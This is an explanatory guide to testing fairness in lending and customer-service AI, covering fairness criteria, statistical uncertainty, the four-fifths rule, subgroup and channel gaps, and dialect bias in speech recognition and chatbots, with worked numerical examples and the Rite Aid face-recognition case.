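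Borrowers from two groups can repay at different rates even when the lender applies the same threshold to both, so a gap in repayment does not prove that the lender set a lower bar for one group. Suppose applicants who score 95 repay 95% of the time and those who score 85 repay 85% of the time, whichever group they belong to, and the lender approves everyone who scores above 80. If 80% of group A's borrowers score 95 and 20% score 85, while group B has the reverse split, then 93% of A's borrowers repay and 87% of B's.

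### Choosing between them

Chhun and colleagues suggest that a firm work through three questions.

1. **Does any rule require equal approval rates?** They conclude that French and EU law does not appear to require them in finance. Even after *Test-Achats*, for example, men's and women's average premiums may differ. The paper does not express an official ACPR position, and no court has confirmed this reading.
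2. **Do the groups differ substantially?** If base rates are far apart, equal approval rates fit badly, and the choice is between the other two criteria. The authors favour equal predictive value if the difference reflects risk that the firm legitimately wants to consider, and equal error rates if it mostly reflects past disadvantage.
3. **Which mistake matters more?** A lender worried about people taking on debts they cannot repay wants its approvals to be reliable, which points to equal predictive value. One that worries about turning away good customers should look at equal error rates.

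The answer to the last question depends on what the decision does to people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts a screening test with a decision to detain someone. When the test only triggers a second look, the serious error is missing someone. With detention, the serious error is holding a person who would not have offended.

The second question is the hardest to answer honestly, because a lender rarely has independent evidence of why its groups differ. The lender also decides whether a difference reflects real risk, and it profits from treating it that way. Whichever criterion a firm chooses, it needs to report the approval gap, because British and EU discrimination claims start from that gap.

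The ACPR paper also describes a way to check whether a model widens a gap between groups. The analyst compares the gap in decisions with the gap in a reference outcome, such as repayment. In the example, creditworthiness differs by 20 points and approvals by 14, so the model narrows the gap. The lender that decided on area alone turned a ten-point difference in repayment into a 60-point difference in approvals. A widened gap is a reason to examine the model or the threshold, whereas a gap that the model merely passes on is a reason to examine the data. If the reference outcome is unreliable, the check is too.

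### The people the lender refused

So far the example has assumed that the lender knows who would have repaid. In practice, it knows this only for the people it approved. It can see that 720 of the 760 borrowers in A and 540 of the 620 in B repaid, but not how many of the 240 people it refused in A, or the 380 it refused in B, would have repaid.

The model could therefore have approved anywhere from 75% to 100% of creditworthy applicants in group A (720 ÷ 960 if every refused applicant was creditworthy, 720 ÷ 720 if none was). In group B the range is 59% to 100%. The model's error rates are equal across the two groups, but the lender's records can't show this because they are also consistent with a large gap in either direction. Nor can the lender use them to check the second half of equal predictive value, which concerns refused applicants.

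Lenders use "reject inference", a family of statistical methods, to estimate how refused applicants would have behaved. Chhun and colleagues describe the methods' success as mixed. The simplest methods assume that refused applicants would have repaid at the same rate as approved applicants with similar data. This assumption fails if the underwriters saw something that the data do not record, and relying on it can make the lender's existing beliefs look like evidence.

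Credit bureau records are better where they exist, because the lender can see whether refused applicants who borrowed elsewhere repaid. These borrowers are not typical of all refused applicants, though, because another lender accepted them, and they may have paid a higher rate.

The most direct method is to approve a small random sample of people whom the model would refuse. In the example, about 84 of every 100 such loans in B would default, which would be expensive for the lender and harm many of the borrowers. A lender can reasonably do this only for small loans and for applicants just below the threshold, so it learns little about the other people the model would refuse.

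### Comparing similar applicants

This is one reason Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues at the FCA prefer a measure that needs no repayment data. *Conditional demographic parity* compares approval rates among people who are alike in some relevant way, such as men and women who have jobs, or who earn more than £50,000. P(*D* = 1 | *W*, *G*) should be the same for every group *G*, where *D* = 1 means approval and *W* is the characteristic that the analyst holds constant.

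Suppose 800 applicants in A and 400 in B have permanent jobs. In both groups, the lender approves 83% of people with permanent jobs and 48% of everyone else. This produces the overall approval rates of 76% and 62% above, even though there is no gap between people with the same job status. If job security predicts repayment within each group, the lender has part of a justification for the overall gap.

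The result depends on which characteristics the analyst holds constant. For the lender that decided on area alone, holding area constant also removes the gap. The analyst would then clear that lender by treating its proxy variable as a legitimate difference between customers. Analysts should therefore control only for characteristics that have already passed a test within groups, and publish the gap with and without the controls.

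Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues also accept that a comparison that holds employment constant leaves out the many reasons why women have worse employment outcomes than men on average. They concede that it may not be socially reasonable to treat employment as free of bias, but they exclude wider inequalities from the measure because these are outside the modeller's control. A public body deciding who gets support might think it has a responsibility to account for them.

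### Differences in price

Approval rates don't measure what borrowers pay. *Empirical Fairness in Credit Scoring*, an online textbook, describes research by Bartlett and others on American mortgages made between 2008 and 2015. After adjusting for measured risk, the researchers found that minority borrowers paid 7.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more on loans to buy a home and 3.6 more on refinancing. On a $300,000 loan, 7.9 basis points come to about $237 a year. Among online lenders, the difference was almost entirely in the interest rate, so a test of approvals would have missed it.

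The usual method splits a price gap into a part explained by risk and an unexplained part. Suppose borrowers in group A pay 8% on average and those in group B pay 9.5%. The analyst estimates how the lender prices risk for A, then applies the same pricing to B's incomes, debts and credit histories. If this gives an average rate of 9.2%, risk explains 1.2 percentage points of the gap and the remaining 0.3 points are unexplained.

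An unexplained remainder can come from discrimination or from a genuine risk factor the analyst left out. The explained part needs as much scrutiny, because it can contain an overcharge that works through a proxy such as area. The split can also change if the analyst starts from B's pricing instead of A's.

Two groups may pay the same on average while a small part of one group pays far more than anyone else, so Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues point to methods that compare different parts of the price distribution, or all of it. Only people who receive an offer have a price, so the price gap belongs next to the approval gap in any report.

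### How much of the gap could be chance

Another batch of applicants would have given slightly different approval rates. A 95% confidence interval shows how much of the measured gap could reasonably be luck. For approval rates *r* and group sizes *n*, it is

gap ± 1.96 × √[*r*ₐ(1 − *r*ₐ) ÷ *n*ₐ + *r*ᵦ(1 − *r*ᵦ) ÷ *n*ᵦ].

The same rates, 76% and 62%, mean very different things in samples of different sizes:

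| Applicants per group | Margin of error | Range for the gap | Range for the approval ratio | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±4 points | 10 to 18 points | 0.77 to 0.87 | 6 points |
| 100 | ±13 points | 1 to 27 points | 0.68 to 0.99 | 18 points |
| 50 | ±18 points | −4 to 32 points | 0.62 to 1.07 | 26 points |

The *minimum detectable difference* in the last column is the smallest true gap that the test has a good chance (here 80%) of finding. It is about 2.8 times the square root in the formula. With 50 applicants per group, the lender would miss a true gap of 14 points about two times in three. A result of "no significant difference" from a sample that small is almost no evidence about whether the lender's outcomes differ between groups.

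Chhun and colleagues want firms to publish a confidence interval with every fairness measure, and the minimum detectable difference for every group in which they find no significant gap. They also advise firms that train their own models to retrain them from different random starting points, because two runs on the same data can produce different gaps. These steps don't account for errors in group labels, which need their own range.

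The formula becomes unreliable for small groups. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, use it only if the group and everyone else each have at least 30 approvals and 30 refusals. The two smaller samples in the table don't meet that threshold. For such cases the paper uses a Bayesian method, which starts with a wide range of possible rates, updates it with the actual counts, and simulates thousands of plausible gaps.

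Some groups are too small for any statistical method to detect a gap in outcomes reliably. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if a lender refuses 30% of all applicants, six refusals in a group of ten are enough to be significant. If it refuses 90%, no group of fewer than 35 can give a significant result, even if the lender refuses every member. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers planted a 15-point gap in the data. Their test found the gap in about 9% of runs when the group had five members, and in about 95% when it had 120.

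That paper recommends that when a test finds no gap in a small group, firms treat the question as unresolved and examine which inputs the system uses, how its rules work and what staff do in practice. If the group has twelve refused applicants, a firm will usually learn more by reading their files than by running a significance test.

Very large samples create the opposite problem. With 100,000 applicants per group, a lender can detect a gap of about half a percentage point, which may not be worth acting on. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) argues that most methods only measure uncertainty and don't help a firm decide whether to fix the system, watch it, collect more data or leave it alone. A firm might decide in advance, for instance, to investigate whenever the whole interval lies above five points, and to collect more data whenever the interval includes both zero and ten.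 The first rule would apply to the gap measured with 1,000 applicants per group, and the second to the gap measured with 50. Neither would apply with 100 per group, so the firm would also need a rule for results in between.

### The four-fifths rule

Many American firms use a simpler rule that treats an approval ratio below 0.8 as a warning. The rule comes from federal employment guidelines issued in 1978, and lenders later adopted it. In June 2026, the Justice Department concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has removed references to them from its hiring regulations, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission announced in July that it intended to rescind them, according to the law firm Ogletree.

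The rule has more serious problems than its legal status. In the example, the ratio is 0.82, so the lender passes despite a 14-point gap that is too large to be due to chance. With 1,000 applicants per group, the uncertainty range for the ratio is 0.77 to 0.87, so the lender could easily have failed with a similar batch of applicants.

Small samples produce false alarms. If a lender approves 70% of both groups in the long run and an analyst checks 20 people from each, the lower approval rate in the sample will be less than four-fifths of the higher one about a quarter of the time.

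The ratio can also mislead when a lender approves nearly everybody or nearly nobody. A lender that approves 98% of A and 92% of B passes with a ratio of 0.94, though it refuses members of B four times as often. One that approves 5% of A and 3.9% of B fails with a ratio of 0.78, even though the approval rates differ by only about one person in a hundred. Chhun and colleagues note that in consumer credit, an average approval rate of 95% leaves almost no room for a ratio below 0.8.

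Some researchers find no scientific basis for the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, or for any other universal threshold. The rule is still useful as a warning because it is easy to calculate and understand. If one group's selection rate is less than 0.8 times another's in a reasonably large sample, that is a good reason to investigate, but a ratio above 0.8 is not a reason to stop investigating.

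### Combined groups

Testing one characteristic at a time can miss the group that a system treats worst. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants: 400 younger men, 400 younger women, 100 older men and 100 older women. It approves 56% of the older women and 76% of each other group.

| Comparison | Approval rates | Approval ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 72% and 76% | 0.95 |
| Older and younger | 66% and 76% | 0.87 |
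| Older women and everyone else | 56% and 76% | 0.74 |

The lender passes the four-fifths rule on sex and age separately, but fails it badly for older women. Chhun and colleagues report that researchers broadly agree that firms should examine such combinations of characteristics.

Combining customer characteristics quickly produces many small groups. Two sexes, five age bands, five ethnic groups and two categories of disability make 100 combinations, so 2,000 applicants would leave an average of 20 in each. The ACPR paper advises merging small groups or redrawing age bands, and setting a minimum group size case by case. It says the popular minimum of 30 does not guarantee a large enough sample, because the number a firm needs depends on the size of the gap it wants to find.

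Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If a perfectly fair lender tests 20 subgroups at the 5% level, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each group is tested at the 0.25% level. This brings the overall chance of a false alarm back to about 5% but makes real gaps harder to find. With 1,000 people per group, the minimum detectable difference rises from about six percentage points to eight. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups, which suits a first search that people will follow up.

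#### Letting an algorithm search

Analysts tend to test the combinations of protected characteristics they already suspect. Kearns and others proposed an algorithm that searches for the combinations analysts miss. It treats the search as a prediction problem, in which a second model uses only applicants' protected characteristics to find the combination whose approval rate differs most from everyone else's. The method multiplies each gap by the group's share of all applicants, so that it doesn't select a very small group whose gap may be due to chance.

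Ferrara and colleagues object that this weighting plays down serious harm to small groups. In the example, older women have a 20-point gap and make up 10% of applicants, which gives a score of 2 points. Women as a whole get the same score because they have a four-point gap and make up half of applicants. The algorithm would rank the two gaps equally, though nearly everyone would consider the one for older women more serious. They would replace the weighting with a significance test that adjusts to each group's size.

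A search for the worst-affected group runs a very large number of tests, so the group it finds will look worse off than it really is. The safest approach is to search in one half of the data and measure the gap in the other. Someone then has to judge whether the group makes sense. A lender can investigate why older women with short credit histories fare worse, for example, but a group that an algorithm has assembled from six unrelated conditions may be just noise.

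### What firms actually do

Practice is much simpler than this. In the spring and autumn of 2025, the ACPR held workshops with banks and insurers that had volunteered to explain how they handle fairness. Chhun and colleagues report that these firms looked almost exclusively at one characteristic at a time, such as sex. Most collected only sex, age and place of residence, plus health data for some insurance policies. Their work on fairness was recent and limited, with measures such as pilot schemes, staff awareness and internal guidelines. These firms were probably among the most advanced, so the average French bank or insurer may well do less.

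Firms have so few characteristics on file that combining them is easy. A firm that holds sex and age can already test outcomes for older women. According to the ACPR paper, combining two or three characteristics faces no serious practical obstacle in most financial uses.

American lenders have been measuring outcomes across groups for longer, but they do not agree much more on how to do it. Black and colleagues interviewed lenders before the CFPB dropped its effects test. These lenders used approval ratios, standardised mean differences (the gap between two groups' average scores, divided by the spread of scores) and marginal effects, which express a gap in percentage points. Each firm set its own threshold for further investigation. One engineer said that firms mostly tested for race and sex, although the law protects other groups, because they believed this satisfied regulators.

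The French firms told the ACPR that they wanted supervisors, and even legislators, to clarify the rules. The paper gives them a method but no numbers. It also warns against leaving these choices to data scientists, which it says often happens. It recommends that boards approve a written fairness policy and ask for regular figures, because the choice of criterion determines how many creditworthy people in each group the firm is prepared to turn away.

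## Testing every channel and every setting in which the system is used

A bank's customers can use its app or call to ask for a payment holiday, which is permission to miss a few loan instalments. In both group A and group B, 80% of those who ask in the app get one, compared with 50% of those who call.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| App users who succeed | 720 of 900 (80%) | 240 of 300 (80%) |
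| Callers who succeed | 50 of 100 (50%) | 350 of 700 (50%) |
| All customers who succeed | 770 of 1,000 (77%) | 590 of 1,000 (59%) |

An analyst who compares the groups within each channel will find no gap, yet group B's overall success rate is 18 percentage points lower than group A's, entirely because B uses the telephone more. The share of customers who use the app is 60 points higher in A, and the app's success rate is 30 points higher than the telephone's, which produces the 18-point gap (0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18).

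Overall rates can mislead too. Suppose that at another bank, group A splits evenly between the channels and succeeds at the same rates as before. In group B, 900 of 1,000 customers use the app, and 630 of them (70%) succeed. The other 100 call, and 20 of them (20%) succeed. Both groups succeed 65% of the time overall, although B does worse in each channel. A bank therefore has to check both the overall rate and the rate in every channel.

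The first bank might reply that callers have more complicated requests. It can check this by comparing similar requests in the two channels. It should not hold the channel constant, because that would hide the gap, as holding area constant did for the invented lender. If similar requests fail more often by telephone, the bank needs to improve its telephone service, because moving callers to the app would help only those who can use it.

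### Following customers from advertisement to complaint

To find where a group loses out, the firm writes down every step at which a customer can drop out, starting with the advertisement. It then counts how many people from each group reach the step and how many continue. Suppose 10,000 people in each group might want a loan, and at each of five steps B continues at 95% of A's rate:

| Step | Continue, A | Continue, B | Remaining, A | Remaining, B | B's total as a share of A's |
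|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| See the advertisement and start applying | 50% | 47.5% | 5,000 | 4,750 | 95% |
| Finish the form | 60% | 57% | 3,000 | 2,708 | 90% |
| Pass the identity check | 90% | 85.5% | 2,700 | 2,315 | 86% |
| Get approval | 70% | 66.5% | 1,890 | 1,539 | 81% |
| Accept the offer and receive the money | 90% | 85.5% | 1,701 | 1,316 | 77% |

Each step has a ratio of 0.95 and easily passes the four-fifths rule, but the whole process fails it. Separate teams usually run marketing, fraud checks and lending, so each can honestly report a small gap. A 5% shortfall at one step may also be too small to detect in that team's sample, even when the combined shortfall is obvious.

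To count how many people in each group complete each step of an application, the firm needs one reference number that stays with the application when the customer changes channel. Without it, someone who gives up on the app and then succeeds by telephone counts as one failure and one success. The firm should also record waiting times, because two groups can finish at the same rate while one waits a week longer. The firm has no records of people who never start an application, so for that first step it has to compare those who do start with census figures for the population it could lend to.

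Complaints need a separate count because they return some refused applicants to the process. Suppose 10% of the applicants the lender refuses in group A complain, compared with 4% in group B, and half of the complaints from each group succeed. Complaints then reverse 5% of refusals in A and 2% in B, even though the complaints team treats both groups alike.

### Why fair parts need not make a fair whole

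A process can disadvantage a group even when no single step has a gap between groups. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, proved that combining fair algorithms can produce an unfair system. They mainly use individual fairness, which requires that people who are alike for the purpose of a decision have similar chances.

Their main example is online advertising. Suppose two people are equally suited to a loan, and a lender bids to show each its advertisement 80% of the time. A shop selling household goods competes for the same space and outbids the lender whenever it bids. It bids for the first person 60% of the time and the second 10% of the time, because the first is more likely to buy. The first person therefore sees the loan advertisement (1 − 0.6) × 0.8 = 32% of the time, and the second sees it (1 − 0.1) × 0.8 = 72% of the time. The lender's own bidding records would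 show no difference between the two people.

Dwork and Ilvento cite Lambrecht and Tucker's finding that advertising meant to be gender-neutral reached men and women unevenly because other advertisers were competing for some people's attention.

The same problem arises when a customer needs only one success out of several attempts, as a student needs a place at only one college. Suppose a broker sends every application to two lenders, each of which approves half of group A and half of group B. In group A, the lenders rely on different evidence and decide independently, so 75% of applicants get at least one approval. In group B, where credit files are short, both lenders rely on the same few records and always agree, so only 50% of applicants get an approval. The broker can find this gap by comparing applicants' results across both lenders, but neither lender can find it in its own data.

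Parts that look unfair alone can also combine into a fair system, so testing the parts separately doesn't show whether the whole system is fair. For advertising, Dwork and Ilvento propose choosing one of the two advertisers at random before either considers the person. With an even draw, both people in the example would see the loan advertisement 40% of the time. Some advertising space would stay empty, however, because the chosen advertiser may not want to bid.

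### Lending online and face to face

Lenders have moved much of their business from branches to websites, and the mortgage research that found minority borrowers paying 7.9 basis points more to buy a home also compares how they fare in each. It uses loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, guarantee against default. The fee they charge for the guarantee depends on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. If two loans are alike in both respects, the lender faces the same credit risk on each, so a difference in interest rate must have another cause.

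*Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending* (2019), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of an early draft, reports that minority borrowers paid 5.3 basis points more at online lenders and that these lenders discriminated about 40% less than face-to-face lenders. Face-to-face lenders also rejected minority applicants about 6% more often than comparable non-minority applicants, while algorithmic lenders showed no difference.

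The published version, *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022), is less favourable to online lenders. It found that the gap in interest rates was similar at both types of lender on these guaranteed loans. The online gap was smaller on loans that the Federal Housing Administration insured between 2009 and 2015, and on refinancing loans that it insured in 2018 and 2019. The 40% figure is therefore poor evidence that online pricing is fairer in general. Automated pricing can remove a loan officer's prejudice and still charge more to people who are unlikely to shop around. NBER gives such pricing as one possible explanation of the gap.

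The best evidence for automation comes from the Paycheck Protection Program, which lent more than $800 billion to American small businesses during the Covid-19 pandemic. Private lenders made the loans, but the government fixed the terms and guaranteed every loan in full, so lenders had no credit risk to assess. But they received far more applications than they could process, so they had to choose whom to serve first.

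*Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) estimated the race of business owners from their names and locations for 4.2 million of these loans. Black-owned businesses received 26.5% of the loans from fintechs (online lenders with highly automated processes), 6.2% of those from the four largest banks and 3.3% of those from small banks.

These shares could partly reflect which businesses applied to which lenders, so the researchers made two further comparisons. At small banks that automated their processing during the programme, the Black-owned share of loans started at 4.4% and rose by six percentage points relative to similar banks. The second comparison used about 280,000 completed applications that Lendio, an online marketplace, had routed to lenders more or less at random. Fintechs showed no racial gap on the applications they received.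 Black-owned businesses routed to a conventional lender were 3.9 percentage points less likely to get a loan from that lender and 5.8 points more likely to get no loan from anyone.

Random routing is a strong design because customers do not choose their channel. A firm can copy it by randomly sending customers with no channel preference to either a chatbot or a member of staff, then comparing outcomes by group. But the lenders in the programme automated tasks such as checking payrolls, not predicting defaults, so the results support automating paperwork but are not evidence that automated credit scores are fair.

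### Device and email data in credit scores

A customer's channel can also become an input to the model. Berg, Burg and colleagues (2018), in *On the Rise of FinTechs*, studied 270,399 purchases from a German online furniture shop that delivered goods first and collected payment later. They looked at data that any website can record when someone visits or registers, and found large differences in default rates:

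| What the website recorded | Lower default rate | Higher default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Desktop computer, 0.74% | Mobile phone, 2.14% |
| Operating system | iOS (Apple), 1.07% | Android, 1.79% |
| Email provider | T-Online, 0.51% | Yahoo, 1.96% |
| Route to the shop | Price comparison and similar sites, 0.64% | Paid advertisement, 1.11% |

A model using only ten such variables had an AUC of 0.696, slightly better than the 0.683 for a credit bureau's score. Combining the variables with the score raised the AUC to 0.736. The researchers attribute much of the variables' predictive power to their link with income. Owning an Apple device is one of the best predictors of being in the top quarter of earners, and T-Online customers have bought a relatively expensive internet package.

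A person who applies by phone because she has no computer could get a lower score because of the channel alone. Berg and colleagues did not compare protected groups, so their results don't show whether a device predicts default among people of the same ethnicity or age. They expected regulators to watch for this problem. They also list Earnest, the student lender in the Massachusetts settlement, among firms that had announced they were using such data.

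One argument for using these variables is that they predicted default about as well for customers without a credit bureau score as for those with one. A lender that ignores them may therefore have to refuse people who have never borrowed. A lender that uses them should test them within groups, as with any proxy variable, and submit identical applications from different devices to see how much the score changes.

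### Speech recognition and dialect

A voice agent usually turns a caller's speech into text, passes the text to a language model that decides what to do, and speaks the reply. Errors in the first stage affect everything that follows. The standard measure is the word error rate:

(*S* + *D* + *I*) ÷ *N*

Here *S* is the number of words the software replaces with wrong ones, *D* the number it leaves out, *I* the number it adds, and *N* the number the person said.

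In 2020, Koenecke and others tested five commercial speech recognition systems on almost 20 hours of interviews with Black and white Americans, matched by age and sex. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases, so the errors came from pronunciation, not only from vocabulary or grammar. For someone calling a bank, the share of badly transcribed samples matters more than the average error rate. Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers* reports that the systems got at least half the words wrong in over 20% of the Black speakers' samples, compared with under 2% of the white speakers'.

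Recent measurements suggest that the problem persists, although they are not directly comparable. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) tested five open speech recognition systems on conversational African American English and found word error rates between 28.5% and 56.4%, well above the systems' rates on their own benchmarks. The systems are mostly older or small models, and these figures alone don't measure a gap between groups.

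In Britain, *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) examined software transcripts of 13 men with non-standard accents and found that about 10% of the content was wrong. The software often replaced verbs and names with similar-sounding words, so staff reading a transcript might not notice the mistakes.

A voice assistant can have a low word error rate and still serve customers badly, because some errors matter much more than others. Missing the word "please" changes nothing, but hearing "fifty" instead of "fifteen" sends the wrong payment. *Mind the Accent Gap* (Haq, Rudovic and colleagues, 2026) tested this at the British bank NatWest, using recordings of spoken financial queries from people with different British accents. Word error rate correlated strongly (−0.93) with how accurately the assistant chose and carried out actions, but it did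 not always reflect whether the customer's task succeeded. Failures related to accent also varied considerably between models and recording conditions. A bank therefore has to measure how often customers with each accent complete their tasks, using the model it plans to buy and the kind of telephone line its customers use.

Callers may get worse service than people who type, even when the software understands them well. *τ-Voice* (2026), a benchmark of customer service tasks published in March, found that voice agents completed 31% to 51% of tasks with clear audio and no interruptions, while a text agent completed 85%. Newer models may have narrowed this difference. Where it remains, any group that relies on the telephone will have a lower overall success rate, as in the payment holiday example, even if the agent understands every accent equally well.

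*Voice Agents* (2026), a survey published in November, found separate evidence on language, accent and age but little on combinations of these characteristics, such as older speakers with a regional accent.

### Matched tests of chatbots and voice agents

In a matched test, an analyst sends the system two requests that are identical except for one feature, such as the customer's name, dialect or language. If the results differ consistently, that feature must be the cause. The method doesn't require records of which group each customer belongs to. A firm can use it before launch and for groups too small to compare statistically.

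The analyst starts with realistic requests, including long and indirect ones, and writes a second version of each in another dialect or language. Speakers of that dialect or language should check that the second version sounds natural and means the same thing. Language models can give different answers to the same request, so the analyst also repeats requests to see how much the results vary by chance.

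Suppose the analyst sends 500 pairs of requests, one in standard English and one in a regional dialect. In 30 pairs only the standard version succeeds, in 10 only the dialect version does, and in the rest both versions get the same result. The gap in success rates is (30 − 10) ÷ 500, or four percentage points. If dialect made no difference, the 40 pairs with different results would split roughly evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would happen about twice in a thousand tests.

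Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, applied this method to two commercial speech models. They generated recordings of 120 texts in 24 synthetic voices that differed in gender, age and accent, then asked the models questions about the recordings' content. OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 answered 93.8% of questions correctly for General American voices and 88.1% for Mandarin-accented ones. Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live scored 94.6% and 89.8%. Both models made nearly twice as many errors with the Mandarin-accented voices, although the gaps in accuracy were only 5.7 and 4.8 percentage points.

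One speech program produced all the voices, so part of the gap may come from how it imitates accents. The researchers checked the method against real recordings using other speech models, and the gaps for each group were similar but not identical. A firm could use synthetic voices to look for problems cheaply, then confirm them with real speakers.

Written dialect can also affect performance. *Lost in the Request* (2026) rewrote instructions to email agents in several varieties of English, and the agents' performance fell on all three benchmarks. The rewritten instructions used each dialect's grammatical features as densely as any real speaker would, so they represent a worst case. Performance fell even when the agent had found the right emails, so improving its search would not have been enough. The model that performed best on standard requests also had significant changes in its results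 in the most conditions, so buying a stronger model does not remove the need to find the stage that fails.

Matched tests can also cover the software that firms use to supervise customer service. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) changes cues about an employee's gender, ethnicity, religion or disability in call transcripts and checks whether an automated grader's verdict changes. Making the same edits to the customer's side would show whether a complaints system treats some customers as less credible.

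#### Tests with real customers

Real customers differ in more than one feature, so a matched test can miss part of what they experience. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people to type requests to a shop's service agent, built on OpenAI's older GPT-4o model, for tasks such as changing or returning an order. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American English. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty.

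The gap was widest among people aged 55 and over (52.1% versus 33.4%), although the older African American English group had only 22 people. The two groups differ in race as well as dialect, so the study cannot show how much of the gap comes from the wording of their messages. Newer models complete more tasks, but a higher average success rate doesn't show that the gap has closed.

Developers often save money by having a second language model play the customer. Seshadri and colleagues compared these simulated customers with real ones at each level of task difficulty. The agent's success rate with simulated customers differed from its rate with real customers by an average of 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American English, the group that the agent served worst.

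#### The ACPR's three layers

Testing a language model is harder than testing a credit score because there is often no single correct answer, and customers rarely state their group. The model may still pick up clues about their group from their language or how they write. Chhun and colleagues suggest testing for fairness at three layers.

At the representational layer, analysts look for stereotyped associations inside the model. They might train a simple classifier on the model's internal numbers to see whether these encode a customer's gender. A firm that rents a model from a supplier usually lacks the access this requires. At the behavioural layer, analysts examine the model's answers to a wide range of requests, as in a matched test. At the allocative layer, they measure the decisions that follow. For example, if a language model summarises loan applications for staff, analysts compare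 the approval rates and errors of the whole process across groups.

Testing only one layer can give misleading results. A stereotype inside the model may never affect a customer. A model that answers short test questions well may still show bias when a question is long, indirect or in several languages. For a lender, the allocative layer matters most, because discrimination law focuses on what customers receive.

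The ACPR paper also warns against relying on a second language model to judge the answers, because it may share the first one's biases. If both models rate a dialect as less polite, for instance, the second may not mark down a curt reply to a customer who uses it. People who know the dialect should grade at least a sample of the answers.

### Why a result may not carry over to another setting

The same model can be fair in one place and unfair in another. The invented lender approves everyone in the north and nobody in the south, which gives approval rates of 80% for A and 20% for B. In another region where each group is split evenly between north and south, the same rule would approve 50% of each group, so a lender that tested it only there would find no gap.

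Using the same score for another product can also create a gap. Suppose the scores divide applicants into three bands:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Low score | 20% | 20% |
| Medium score | 30% | 60% |
| High score | 50% | 20% |
| Approved for a small loan (medium or high score) | 80% | 80% |
| Approved for a large loan (high score only) | 50% | 20% |

The lender could test its small loans thoroughly, find equal approval rates, and then create a 30-point gap by using the score for large loans. A gap can also appear over time, for example if a large employer closes, so firms need to keep checking after launch.

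In Bartlett's mortgage research, for example, whether online lenders had smaller gaps depended on the type of loan and when it was made. Howell and colleagues found that automating a bank's processes increased lending to Black-owned businesses more in places with greater hostility towards Black people, measured partly by racist internet searches. A bank elsewhere may therefore not see the same improvement.

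Before moving a system, a firm should compare the old and new settings: who the customers are, how the groups differ in the data the model uses, where the threshold lies, what equipment customers have and what staff do with the result. If any of these differs materially, the earlier fairness result no longer applies and the firm needs a new outcome test. Supplier certificates and published benchmarks are limited in the same way, because their results come from a particular test setting.

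#### Face recognition at Rite Aid

A case brought by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in December 2023 shows how much the setting matters. The FTC, which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used face recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to identify people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. The software compared shoppers with a database of images and alerted staff to any match. Staff then followed some customers around the store, searched them, told them to leave or called the police.

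According to the complaint, Rite Aid did not test the software's accuracy before using it, added many poor-quality images to the database, and had no effective procedure for tracking false matches. In one five-day period, the system issued more than 900 alerts for a single image, in over 130 stores across the country. No shopper could have visited all those stores in five days, so even a basic check of the alerts would have revealed a problem.

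The FTC alleged that Rite Aid's face recognition system was more likely to produce false matches in stores in mainly Black and Asian areas than in mainly white ones. Rite Aid's choice of stores made this worse. About 80% of its stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with face recognition were in other areas. Stores in these other areas were therefore roughly six times as likely to have the system. Even if the software had been equally accurate for everyone, Black, Asian and Hispanic shoppers would probably have faced more false accusations, because they were more likely to shop where Rite Aid used it.

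Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said the system was a pilot in a limited number of stores. No court ruled on the facts because the company settled, agreeing not to use face recognition for security or surveillance for five years. A laboratory test could have measured the software's accuracy for different faces, but not the quality of Rite Aid's images, the behaviour of its staff or its choice of stores.

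### Choosing which combinations to test

A test plan can be a grid in which each cell combines one customer group, one channel and one setting. Six groups, four channels and five settings make 120 cells, more than most firms can test properly.

A carefully chosen set of 30 cells is enough to test every group in every channel, every group in every setting and every channel in every setting. The firm pairs each of the six groups with each of the five settings and rotates through the four channels as it goes. It will still miss a problem that needs a particular combination of all three, such as a voice agent that fails older callers only when they ask about mortgages. Rotation is therefore a good way to search for unexpected problems, but the firm should choose the most important cells deliberately. A reasonable rule is to work in this order:

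1. Measure each group's overall outcome in each setting, across all channels. The firm can usually do this from existing records, and it is the only test that detects the gap in the payment holiday example.
2. Test every cell where a mistake could cause serious harm that is hard to reverse, such as losing a home or facing a false accusation of theft, however few customers it contains.
3. Test cells where there is a specific reason to expect a gap. The group may depend on that channel much more than others do, researchers may have found that the technology works badly for it, or the firm may be using the system there for the first time.
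4. Use the remaining budget for the rotation, so that the firm also tests cells nobody was worried about.

The firm should test every cell and choose the method based on how many customers are in it. Where there are too few for a statistical comparison, the firm can run matched tests and watch people use the service.

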